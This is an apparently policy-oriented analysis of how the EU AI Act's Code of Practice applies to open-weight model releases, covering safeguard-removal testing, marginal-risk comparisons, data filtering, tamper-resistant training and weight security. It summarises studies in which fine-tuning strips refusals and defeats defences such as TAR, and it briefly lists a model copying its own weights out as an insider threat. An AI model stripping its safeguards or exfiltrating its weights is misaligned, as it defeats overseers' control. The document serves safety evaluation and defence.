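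OpenAI also had METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the method under a nondisclosure agreement (METR, 2025). METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reports adopting nine. METR considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, which concerned the threshold for High capability. OpenAI had not published clear criteria for that threshold. It told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders who see the scores therefore cannot tell what score would have counted as too dangerous. A signatory could keep such criteria from the public, but Measure 4.1 would require it to describe and justify them in the Framework it gives the AI Office.

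The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could implement in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review also excluded modifiers with more resources than its imagined attacker. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result. Someone without the start-up's money or skill could then misuse that version. Appendix 3.2 is open to the same problem, because it sets the minimum standard by the abilities of those who would misuse the model, and they may download a version modified by more capable, honest developers.

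### The safety gap

Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and also tried to give it new skills. A simpler test measures only the effect of removing the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this. It defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

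One way to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability is to multiply its accuracy by its compliance. Accuracy is the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, in which most questions are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The estimate is zero for a model that always refuses, however much it knows, and equals the accuracy score for a model that always complies.

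The team tested five Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Compliance changed dramatically. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered ones answered up to 95%. (Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, was an exception and complied far more often than the others even before anyone altered it.)

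A rough calculation shows why the gap grows with size. Suppose compliance is 5% with safeguards and 95% without them at every model size. The smallest Llama model then scores 0.03 with safeguards (0.55 × 0.05) and 0.52 without (0.55 × 0.95), a gap of about 0.50. The largest scores 0.04 and 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. With safeguards, the two models look almost equally harmless, although the larger one contains much more knowledge. A test of the released version therefore becomes more misleading as models become more capable.

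The pattern matters more than the exact figures. With four answers to choose from, random guessing would score 25%, so a score of 55% represents less knowledge than it might seem. Recognising a correct answer is also much easier than guiding someone through an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families of models, with ordinary safeguards, and could apply only one of their two removal methods to the largest model. One method made the models' answers to harmless questions noticeably worse, while the other had almost no effect on them. A provider that used only the more damaging method would underestimate what a competent attacker could do, which is a practical reason to require state-of-the-art elicitation, as the Code does.

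### What other publishers have tested

Few publishers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. Dombrowski and colleagues examined what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed by mid-2025 and found no sign that any of them had tested models with the safeguards removed. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluation approaches for the particular risks of open weights and reviews how developers evaluated open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one of the 37 model families met approaches 1 to 4, and most met none of them. The review measures general practice, not compliance with the Act, but it suggests that a signatory that followed Appendix 3 thoroughly would be doing much more than most developers do.

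Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed an evaluation of the model three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. CAISI (2026) also reports in a summary of the findings that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits.

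The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test, so its ability on that test remained unknown. A provider can avoid this problem by giving testers a version without refusals, but independent testers usually depend on the provider for one. These outside evaluations could not influence Z.AI's decision to release GLM-5.2, because anyone could already download the weights. The Next Web adds that Z.AI published no safety framework for the model.

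Some publishers have done more. For example, Thinking Machines tested fine-tuned versions of Inkling, and Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks. But Thinking Machines and OpenAI both justified publication partly by comparing their models with others that people could already download, and the Code restricts that kind of argument.

### How far can a provider rely on marginal risk?

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much releasing an open-weight model would increase or decrease a risk relative to existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. It also reports a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by marginal risk. If criminals can already download a model that gives them certain help, publishing another that gives the same help may change very little. Blocking the new model would then sacrifice its benefits without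 preventing much harm.

The Code allows such comparisons. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information that is not tied to their own model, and its examples include market analyses of what other available models can do. Signatories use this information when they design tests and estimate risk. Some of the specified risks require a comparison. In Appendix 1.4, the risks from weapons and from cyber offence include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and judging whether a model does this requires knowing how high the barriers were before.

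However, a signatory must base its tiers for the specified risks on what the model itself can do. It might try to define the top tier relative to other models, for example as "more capable than any model already available for download". The wording of Measure 4.1 may not rule that out, but the signatory would also have to justify how the tier ensures that the risk is acceptable, which would be hard if the tier rose whenever any company published a stronger model. A provider can therefore use marginal risk to refine its estimate, but it still needs a limit that does not depend on what other companies release.

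### When a public model can serve as the reference

Appendix 2 allows a more formal comparison, under which a signatory can treat its model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Success brings real savings. For the risk in question, the signatory need not commission independent external evaluations before release or give outside evaluators special access afterwards. It must still identify and analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. (The Code's exemption from security duties also depends on a comparison with public models, but with a simpler test.)

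The reference model must first qualify by its age or its own full assessment, as the conditions for this lighter treatment require. The signatory must then show three things about the new model:

- It foresees no materially different scenario for the risk.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards and the ways people can use them, is likely to increase the risk materially.

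For these comparisons, the glossary limits "model" to a single version, so a signatory can't combine the best biology score from one version of the reference model with the best cyber score from another.

Suppose a signatory wants to publish a new model and is considering three possible reference models. With its safeguards removed, the new model scores 40 on a biology benchmark and 55 on a cyber benchmark. The reference models' scores are also for versions without safeguards, and all the figures are invented.

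| Possible reference | Biology | Cyber | Can it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: published for download in 2024, with thorough documentation | 43 | 31 | For biology only |
| Model B: published for download in 2026 by a company that has sent the AI Office no Model Report | 45 | 60 | No |
| Model C: the signatory's own model, fully assessed in 2026 and available only through its servers | 44 | 58 | No |

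Model A was on the market before the Code, and the signatory has its weights and enough other information to assess it. The signatory can use it as a point of comparison for biology as long as there are no other reasonable grounds to consider its biological risks unacceptable, but not for cyber, because the new model scores far higher there. Each risk is compared separately, so the signatory would save effort on biology and do the full work on cyber.

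The Code treats model B differently than a pure marginal-risk argument would. Anyone can download B, and it outscores the new model on both tests, so the new model may add little to what attackers already have. But B entered the market after the Code was published and has not been through the Code's process, so nobody has established that its risks are acceptable. The signatory may still mention B in its risk estimate under Measure 3.1. GLM-5.2 is in much the same position, since it appeared in 2026 and Z.AI, which has not signed the Code, has made no commitment to produce a Model Report.

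Model C has passed a full assessment and outscores the new model, but it was assessed as a hosted service. Once the new model's weights are public, someone could fine-tune away its refusals and share the result, which nobody can do with C. That makes the scenario materially different. The comparison would be valid if the signatory planned to host the new model too.

A reference can also lose its status. If researchers discovered in 2027 that a fine-tuned Model A gave serious help with biological weapons, the signatory would have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. A company that hosted its model could restrict access in the meantime, but a company that had published its weights would be running the missing tests after other people had downloaded the model.

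The route will probably become less useful to leading publishers over time. A public model from before July 2025 qualifies more easily as a reference, but newer models increasingly outperform it. A more recent reference model must have gone through the full process, and the signatory must know it in detail, which in practice often means the signatory developed it.

### What a test at release can miss

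Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that small marginal risks can add up over successive releases. Suppose five companies each publish a model, and the models score 30%, 33%, 36%, 39% and 42% on a test of cyber capability. Each model is only three points better than the one before, so each company can truthfully report a small marginal risk. Under a fixed limit of 40%, a signatory could not publish the fifth model. This is the main reason for a signatory to set tiers by absolute capability, but the tiers help only if the signatory doesn't raise them whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model.

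Appendix 2 could allow a similar drift if each new model became the reference for the next, since it lets signatories disregard minor gains in capability. The wording suggests a partial safeguard, because a newer reference must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix treats a model that used the lighter route as not having completed all of it.

People also keep finding ways to get more from the same weights. A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist when the company releases it. The commenter points to fine-tuning and to scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

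A test of GLM-5.2's published weights in June would have missed a large amount of capability that further training could add. Z.AI trained the model further to produce GLM-5.3, which scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench and appeared only two months after anyone could download GLM-5.2. This does not show what a criminal group could have done, because Z.AI knew its own model well and had far more resources than most attackers.

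In the gpt-oss study, by contrast, an expert team with a large budget barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss had already received extensive training in carrying out tasks, and that its remaining failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. The two cases suggest that the room for improvement varies a lot between models. A provider therefore has to try to improve its own model before it can say how much room is left.

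A provider can learn more by testing a model at several levels of effort than from a single score. At METR's request, OpenAI tested whether giving the model more computing power per question raised its results on one biology test, and found no further improvement. For professional-level cyber challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network. Such trends help predict what an attacker could gain by putting more effort into today's methods, but are of little use for predicting gains from methods that nobody has invented.

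No test at release can put a firm upper limit on what others will eventually do with the weights. The Code requires an estimate with a safety margin rather than a firm limit, and Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to consider how likely their mitigations are to become less effective. An attacker's gain from any particular model is also limited. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, but at some point this costs nearly as much as building a comparable model. As that cost falls and stronger models appear, old weights matter less to attackers who have alternatives. This argument is strongest for marginal risk. If the old weights become capable of serious harm, the total risk remains even when other models pose it too.

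The provider can also repeat the tests, since it still has the weights. Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points that may depend on time, user access or new tools. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious triggers for evaluations before an open-weight release than for a hosted one. A signatory that first hosts the model can retest it as outside developers build better tools, and can still withhold the weights if the results are bad.

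## Which safeguards last after the weights are downloaded?

Measure 5.1 of the Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations. A signatory may choose among them or use others, as long as its choice is appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how it releases the model. Most of the examples are written for a provider that runs the model itself. The table shows what happens to each one when someone else runs or retrains a downloaded copy.

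| Example in Measure 5.1 | After download | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Lasts, within limits | The model never learned the material, so an attacker has to teach it or supply it |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Depends on the provider's servers | Users can switch off any filter that comes with the weights |
| Training the model to refuse or to give unhelpful answers | Travels with the weights, but removable | Further training reverses it |
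| Staging access | Depends on the provider's servers | The provider keeps what it learned during the earlier stages, but can no longer restrict anyone |
| Tools that help other actors reduce risk | Lasts for people who choose to use them | Attackers can ignore them |
| Techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees | Travels with the weights, but removable | A guarantee about one set of weights does not cover an altered set |
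| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identification and incident monitoring | Depends mostly on other people's systems | A user can remove an identifier from a copy, but a website can still turn away agents without one |
| Emerging techniques, such as making a model's reasoning transparent | Mostly travels with the weights, but removable | Further training can change how the model reasons, and any monitor runs on the user's machine |

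A model's refusals can fail even when nobody tries to remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can erode safeguards. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

This is the main reason for a provider to publish a safety classifier with its weights. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that flags dangerous requests or answers. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release but trivial to disable. The hospital has no reason to disable the classifier, which may catch answers the model would have refused before fine-tuning.

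Casper and colleagues sort the technical safeguards for open-weight models into five kinds: curating the training data, training the model to resist tampering, testing how it behaves when tampered with, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies after release. They say a 2025 overview by the UK AI Security Institute covers the same five. Only data curation and tamper-resistant training make the published weights themselves harder to misuse. The other three give the provider information it can act on.

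### Filtering the training data

Most early attempts to build durable safeguards altered a model that had already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to prevent models from learning it. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch. They trained one on all the available text and others on the same collection with documents on weapons-relevant biology removed.

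The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search checked every document against a list of terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern, and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each one really dealt with the sensitive subjects or only shared some of their vocabulary. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

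For the long main phase of training, the team used only the keyword search and discarded every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. For the short final phase, the team compared this approach, which removed about 9% of documents, with the full two-stage filter, which removed about 5%.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, against 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also added a version in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

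O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples). The models resisted substantially throughout, for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

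The team found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. It cautions that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, though a better classifier could discard fewer.

In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and they accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they contain only harmless substitutes. Producing dangerous material would require rarer expertise, although nobody has established how much material an attacker would need.

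That cost would deter an amateur, but a group with the €1 million budget in the Code's security provisions might still pay it and then share the retrained model. A provider that relies on the cost of retraining therefore has to consider the best-funded attacker.

### What filtering leaves open

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

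The team had some success with circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects. Models trained this way were poor at using the abstracts, and combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

How much this weakness matters is unclear. As O'Brien and colleagues note, a person who can search for the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. But answering a question from a single abstract is much easier than finding, judging and combining dozens of sources. Human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, in which case filtering would still help. They know of no direct test of this in large models. A signatory would have to address the question for its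 own model, because its tests must include common tools such as web search.

Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

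If this is right, filtering training data suits only some of the risks the Code requires signatories to assess. Of the four specified risks, it suits biological and chemical weapons best. Cyber offence is harder because, as Casper and colleagues point out, attack and defence draw on closely related skills. A provider could remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that is very good at finding faults in code would still have much of what an attacker needs. Harmful manipulation and loss of control depend largely on a model's behaviour and on general skills such as persuasion and planning, so a filter has less to remove.

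The experiment's small scale is another limitation. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/400 of the Act's threshold. A larger model might learn the same facts from fewer mentions or work them out from harmless text. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as unresolved.

Evidence from larger models is thin and less encouraging. Casper and colleagues interpret OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b as showing that the filtering used for that model was ineffective. The model has about 17 times as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. They suggest that success may depend on the filter's details. Filters are hard to compare because developers rarely disclose how much text they removed or how they chose it.

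A provider also has to decide very early whether to filter the training data. It may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A company that trains a model for its own servers and later considers publishing it will have missed the chance to use filtering, the best-supported safeguard on the list.

### Training a model to resist tampering

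Tamper-resistant training is attractive because a provider can apply it to a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) proposed TAR, the best-known early method, to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. TAR first disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It then repeatedly simulates an attacker trying to restore the lost ability, and adjusts the weights to make the attempt fail.

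Methods of this kind look for weights θ that minimise a quantity of roughly this form:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_align measures how far the published model falls short of being safe and useful. R measures how far the attacked model falls short of what the provider wants, such as still refusing dangerous requests, and λ sets how much R counts. The difficulty is that the provider chooses the simulated attack before release, and the attacker chooses the real one afterwards.

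Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of adversarial fine-tuning and that the model kept its harmless abilities. They tested 28 attacks, with up to 5,000 steps. At the time this was a large advance over refusals, which a few steps of fine-tuning can remove.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, using the models that the original teams had released. They used only the types of attack that each defence was meant to withstand, and both defences failed. In some cases, repeating the original attack a few times with the training examples in a different random order was enough. The TAR model's score on WMDP-Bio rose from about 25%, the score expected from guessing, to above 60% after the most successful attacks, close to the undefended model's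 score.

Part of the explanation is how the first evaluation reported its results. Its main result was an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same method on the same biological data with different settings. An attacker needs only one attempt to work, so a provider should report the worst result as well as the average.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended models on data unrelated to the restricted subject. Much of the dangerous ability came back, so the defensive training had hidden it rather than removed it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the restricted subject after the same kind of fine-tuning. The safeguards in a later version of the TAR model were harder to bypass by changing the question format, but the model had become overcautious about ordinary biology and had lost some general ability.

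Newer methods have done somewhat better but have not solved the problem. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, and found two basic strategies. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to make its general abilities collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

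The team tested six defences on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights each. It attacked every defended model in three settings, for a total of 72 runs, using the same attack throughout but running it for longer than usual. A scoring system rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no use) to 1 (very useful). In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1, the six defended versions finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version reached 0.528.

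The best result came from a defence called VAA on the model Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07. But VAA greatly reduced Zephyr's general ability, which scored 0.43 before any attack, compared with 0.66 without the defence. On another model, Qwen3, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but general ability fell sharply at the same time, so the attacker would have ended up with a less capable model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, used a single set of harmful examples, and cannot say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

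Other research agrees with these results. Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. An attacker might overcome even a defence that lasts thousands of steps in minutes, for tens of dollars. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal processing, at much lower cost and without changing the weights.

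Attacks may also become easier for reasons unrelated to the published model. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that an attacker can delegate much of the engineering needed to get round a safeguard to a capable AI assistant. A safeguard that takes a specialist's skill to defeat today may therefore take much less skill to defeat in a few years.

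### Unlearning and removable modules

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. In principle, the provider can train on everything and remove the dangerous parts later. In practice, according to Casper and colleagues, attackers have consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of training steps. Methods that take longer to undo tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Unlearning may still be useful as a second layer of protection, as circuit breaking was in *Deep Ignorance*, but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not show that the knowledge is gone.

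O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information about dangerous biology. They had another AI model rewrite thousands of scientific documents to include errors, then added these documents to the final phase of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that the scattered errors did not give them a coherent false belief.

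A provider might instead try to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate module during training, then keep that module for vetted users of its own service and publish the rest of the model. With filtering, a company has to train two models if it wants to offer the knowledge to some customers and withhold it from the public. A separate module would let it train only one. But a clean separation is difficult to achieve, and any dangerous knowledge that leaks into the rest of the weights is published with them.

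For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement in which developers train one filtered model and give trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive material. This works because a filtered model can use text in its prompt. When the weights are public, that ability is a weakness, since anyone who can assemble a similar database can connect it to a downloaded copy.

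### What could a provider claim?

The Code does not specify how robust is "sufficiently robust", but the purpose of safety mitigations under the Code is to ensure that the systemic risks are acceptable. How much a safeguard has to withstand therefore depends on how heavily the provider relies on it to justify release.

If a provider's testers remove a fairly weak model's refusals, train it hard on the relevant subjects, give it search tools, and still find it far below every dangerous tier, the provider can argue that the risks are acceptable even if every safeguard fails. Refusals and a classifier are still worth including because they prevent careless misuse and help honest businesses.

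The provider should still describe its safeguards accurately. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to cover each safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations. A provider that described such a model as tamper-resistant would be making an unnecessary claim that current evidence does not support.

If a model is near a dangerous tier, however, the provider needs at least one safeguard to keep working. For example, a biological risk tier might begin at 40% on some test, with a safety margin of ten points (all figures here are invented). The model would score 55% without filtering but scores 20% with it, rising to 28% after testers try to teach it the missing material. Adding the margin gives 38%, so the model seems to pass. But if the retrained model scores 42% when testers also supply relevant papers, the provider has to use that figure, and the model fails even before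 the margin is added.

The provider could respond by measuring how well people do with the same papers but no model. If they do almost as well, the model adds little, which would be a good reason to lower the estimated risk. It would not make the safeguard more robust, so the Model Report should keep the argument about risk separate from the argument about robustness.

Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a stated kind of attacker, and compare such claims to the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A provider could similarly state how much retraining its filtered model withstood, the quality of the data used, and the attacking team's budget, with results both with and without supplied documents. Another team could check such a claim, and the AI Office could compare the attacker in it with those in the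 provider's risk scenarios.

A safe that resists a break-in for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm can bring help in that time. But nobody interrupts an attacker working on downloaded weights, so delay helps only if it makes the attacker give up.

Recital (a) of the Code adds that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For biological risk, data filtering has the best published evidence of any safeguard that lasts after the weights are released, so the publisher of a model near a dangerous tier would have trouble justifying leaving it out. But using the best available method does not make a mitigation sufficient. Samwald and colleagues make no allowance for immature technology, so the ban on proceeding with an unacceptable risk applies even if no better safeguard exists.

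Providers face an even harder position if their model is near a dangerous tier in cyber offence. No safeguard in these studies has been shown to limit hacking skills as well as filtering limits biological knowledge, and removing those skills would also make the model worse at programming and less useful to defenders. For now, such a provider would have to show that the model stays below the tier with every safeguard removed, or keep the weights on its own servers.

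## What is left of the cybersecurity duty after publication?

A provider that keeps its weights on its own servers must protect them from theft. Article 55(1)(d), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires "adequate" protection and specifies no event that ends the duty. Recital 115, in the European Commission's text, extends the duty over the model's lifecycle "if appropriate". People may use a published model for years, so the duty could last that long, and only the words "adequate" and "if appropriate" allow it to be reduced.

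The Act sets no end point for the cybersecurity duty, but the Code does. Under Commitment 6, as Samwald and colleagues wrote it, a signatory can stop protecting a model once anyone can download the weights, or once it has securely deleted them. The commitment is meant to reduce the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. After the weights are public, encrypting the provider's own copy can't keep them secret.

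Recital 115 lists more dangers than Commitment 6 does. One is the circumvention of safety measures, which becomes easier once the weights are public. The Code deals with that danger mainly under Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, which still applies after publication. A signatory that publishes the weights can therefore stop guarding them, but it is still responsible for how easily others can remove the safeguards.

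A provider that has not signed the Code can't rely on the Code's end point for the cybersecurity duty. It would have to persuade the Commission that protecting public weights from theft serves no purpose, which should be easy. It would also have to show that nothing else about the model still needs protection, and that is harder.

### Security before publication

A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the signatory expects. The outside attacker is the group described earlier, ten professionals with a budget of €1 million. The Code assumes that they already have extensive infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The required list does not explicitly mention state intelligence services, which would be much stronger, but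 the developer of a leading model would have trouble arguing that it expects no interest from states.

Under the Code, insider threats include disgruntled employees, spies who get themselves hired, accidental leaks, and a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

Appendix 4 sets out the measures in five groups:

- General security includes multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates.
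- Protection of unreleased weights includes encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy, and alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device.
- Controls on the software and people that can reach unreleased weights include access checks at least every six months and limits on how fast data can leave.
- Measures against insiders include background checks, isolated environments for running the model, and checks for tampering with the training data.
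- Assurance includes independent reviews, simulated attacks, and a team that responds to alerts.

Limits on how fast data can leave a server slow the theft of a large model because its weights are so big. A model with 3 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 3 terabytes. If the server can send out only one megabyte per second, copying the whole model takes about 35 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

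A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. It can also phase the measures in as the model becomes more capable.

### Why a leak matters when release is planned

A company that intends to publish its weights next month still has reason to spend money guarding them until then. Under Measure 4.2, it may release the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If a thief publishes the weights before the company finishes its tests, and the tests then show that the model is too dangerous to release, the company can no longer withhold it.

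The stolen copy may also differ from the one the company meant to publish. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its own service on 23 October 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without those cuts solved 90.5%. Anyone who stole the uncut version in October would have bypassed both the filtering and the 12-day delay. (Moonshot has not signed the Code, so Commitment 6 did not apply to it.)

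If someone stole and circulated the weights of a leading closed model, defenders would also lose the time they have to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

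The Code does not specify who has to make the weights public for the commitment to end. If a thief posts them on a file-sharing site, a literal reading would release the signatory from Commitment 6 for that model. This is less strange than it sounds, since guarding the remaining copies would no longer keep the weights secret. The signatory would still have to find out how the thief got in, because its other models may be exposed in the same way. (It would also have to report the theft as a serious incident.)

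### What still needs protection

A provider that publishes one set of weights still has other things to protect. The Code explicitly covers some of them, but the duty to protect the others comes only from the Act's general wording.

| What needs protection | Why it matters after publication | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and versions | They may be more capable than the published one | Stated in the Code, which protects "unreleased" weights |
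| Versions without safeguards | They may contain abilities that the provider removed before release | Partly stated: the Code requires security when evaluators use them. Otherwise inferred from "unreleased" |
| Training infrastructure | An intruder could steal or sabotage the next model | Stated while the infrastructure holds a model that Commitment 6 covers. Otherwise inferred from Article 55(1)(d) |
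| The official download | An intruder could replace it with an altered file | Inferred from Article 55(1)(d). The Code has no measure for it |

Whether the cybersecurity commitment still covers unreleased versions after one version is published depends on what "model" means. In the Code's glossary, the word refers to the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". The better reading is that the commitment covers each version until its own weights are public, because under recital (i) signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. A company could argue that publishing any version ends the commitment for all of them, but that would defeat the purpose of protecting unreleased weights.

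How much protection a version without safeguards needs depends on how the provider made the published version safer. If the two differ only in their refusals, stealing the one without safeguards saves an attacker a little fine-tuning. If the provider filtered the training data, an unfiltered version contains the knowledge kept out of the public one. Providers that rely on filtering, the most durable safeguard available, therefore have the most need to protect the unfiltered version after publication. They can instead securely delete it, which ends the commitment for that version.

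Although the contents of the official download are no longer secret, users still need to know that they have the file the provider tested. An intruder who took over the provider's account on a hosting site could upload a version altered to write insecure code. To guard against this, the provider can sign the file cryptographically, so that users' software can detect any change to it. This protects honest users but does not stop people who want an altered model. A signatory that skipped this step would not breach Commitment 6, which ended on publication, but the AI Office could reasonably ask whether its protection was still "adequate" under the Act.

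### How one open release affects other companies

Commitment 6 also exempts a model whose weights are not public if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

Suppose three signatories, X, Y and Z, each have a model on their own servers, and the best public model scores 50 on some measure of capability. X then publishes its weights. (All the figures are invented.)

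| Provider | Model's score | Before X publishes | After X publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | Must protect the model | Commitment ends because the weights are public |
| Y | 60 | Must protect the model | Exempt because X's model is more capable |
| Z | 80 | Must protect the model | Must still protect the model |

Y no longer has to follow Appendix 4 for its model, even though it has neither changed that model nor published anything. Z keeps its obligation until someone publishes a model that scores above 80. If Z still runs an older model that scores 65, the exemption covers that model immediately.

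X did not need to be a signatory for this. Under the glossary's definition, the public model must itself be a model with systemic risk, but nobody has to have assessed it or found it safe. The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models is much stricter, since a recent reference model must have passed a full assessment. The difference makes some sense because that rule excuses a signatory from safety work on a model it is about to release, so the reference model has to be safe. The security exemption concerns only the marginal risk from what a thief would gain.

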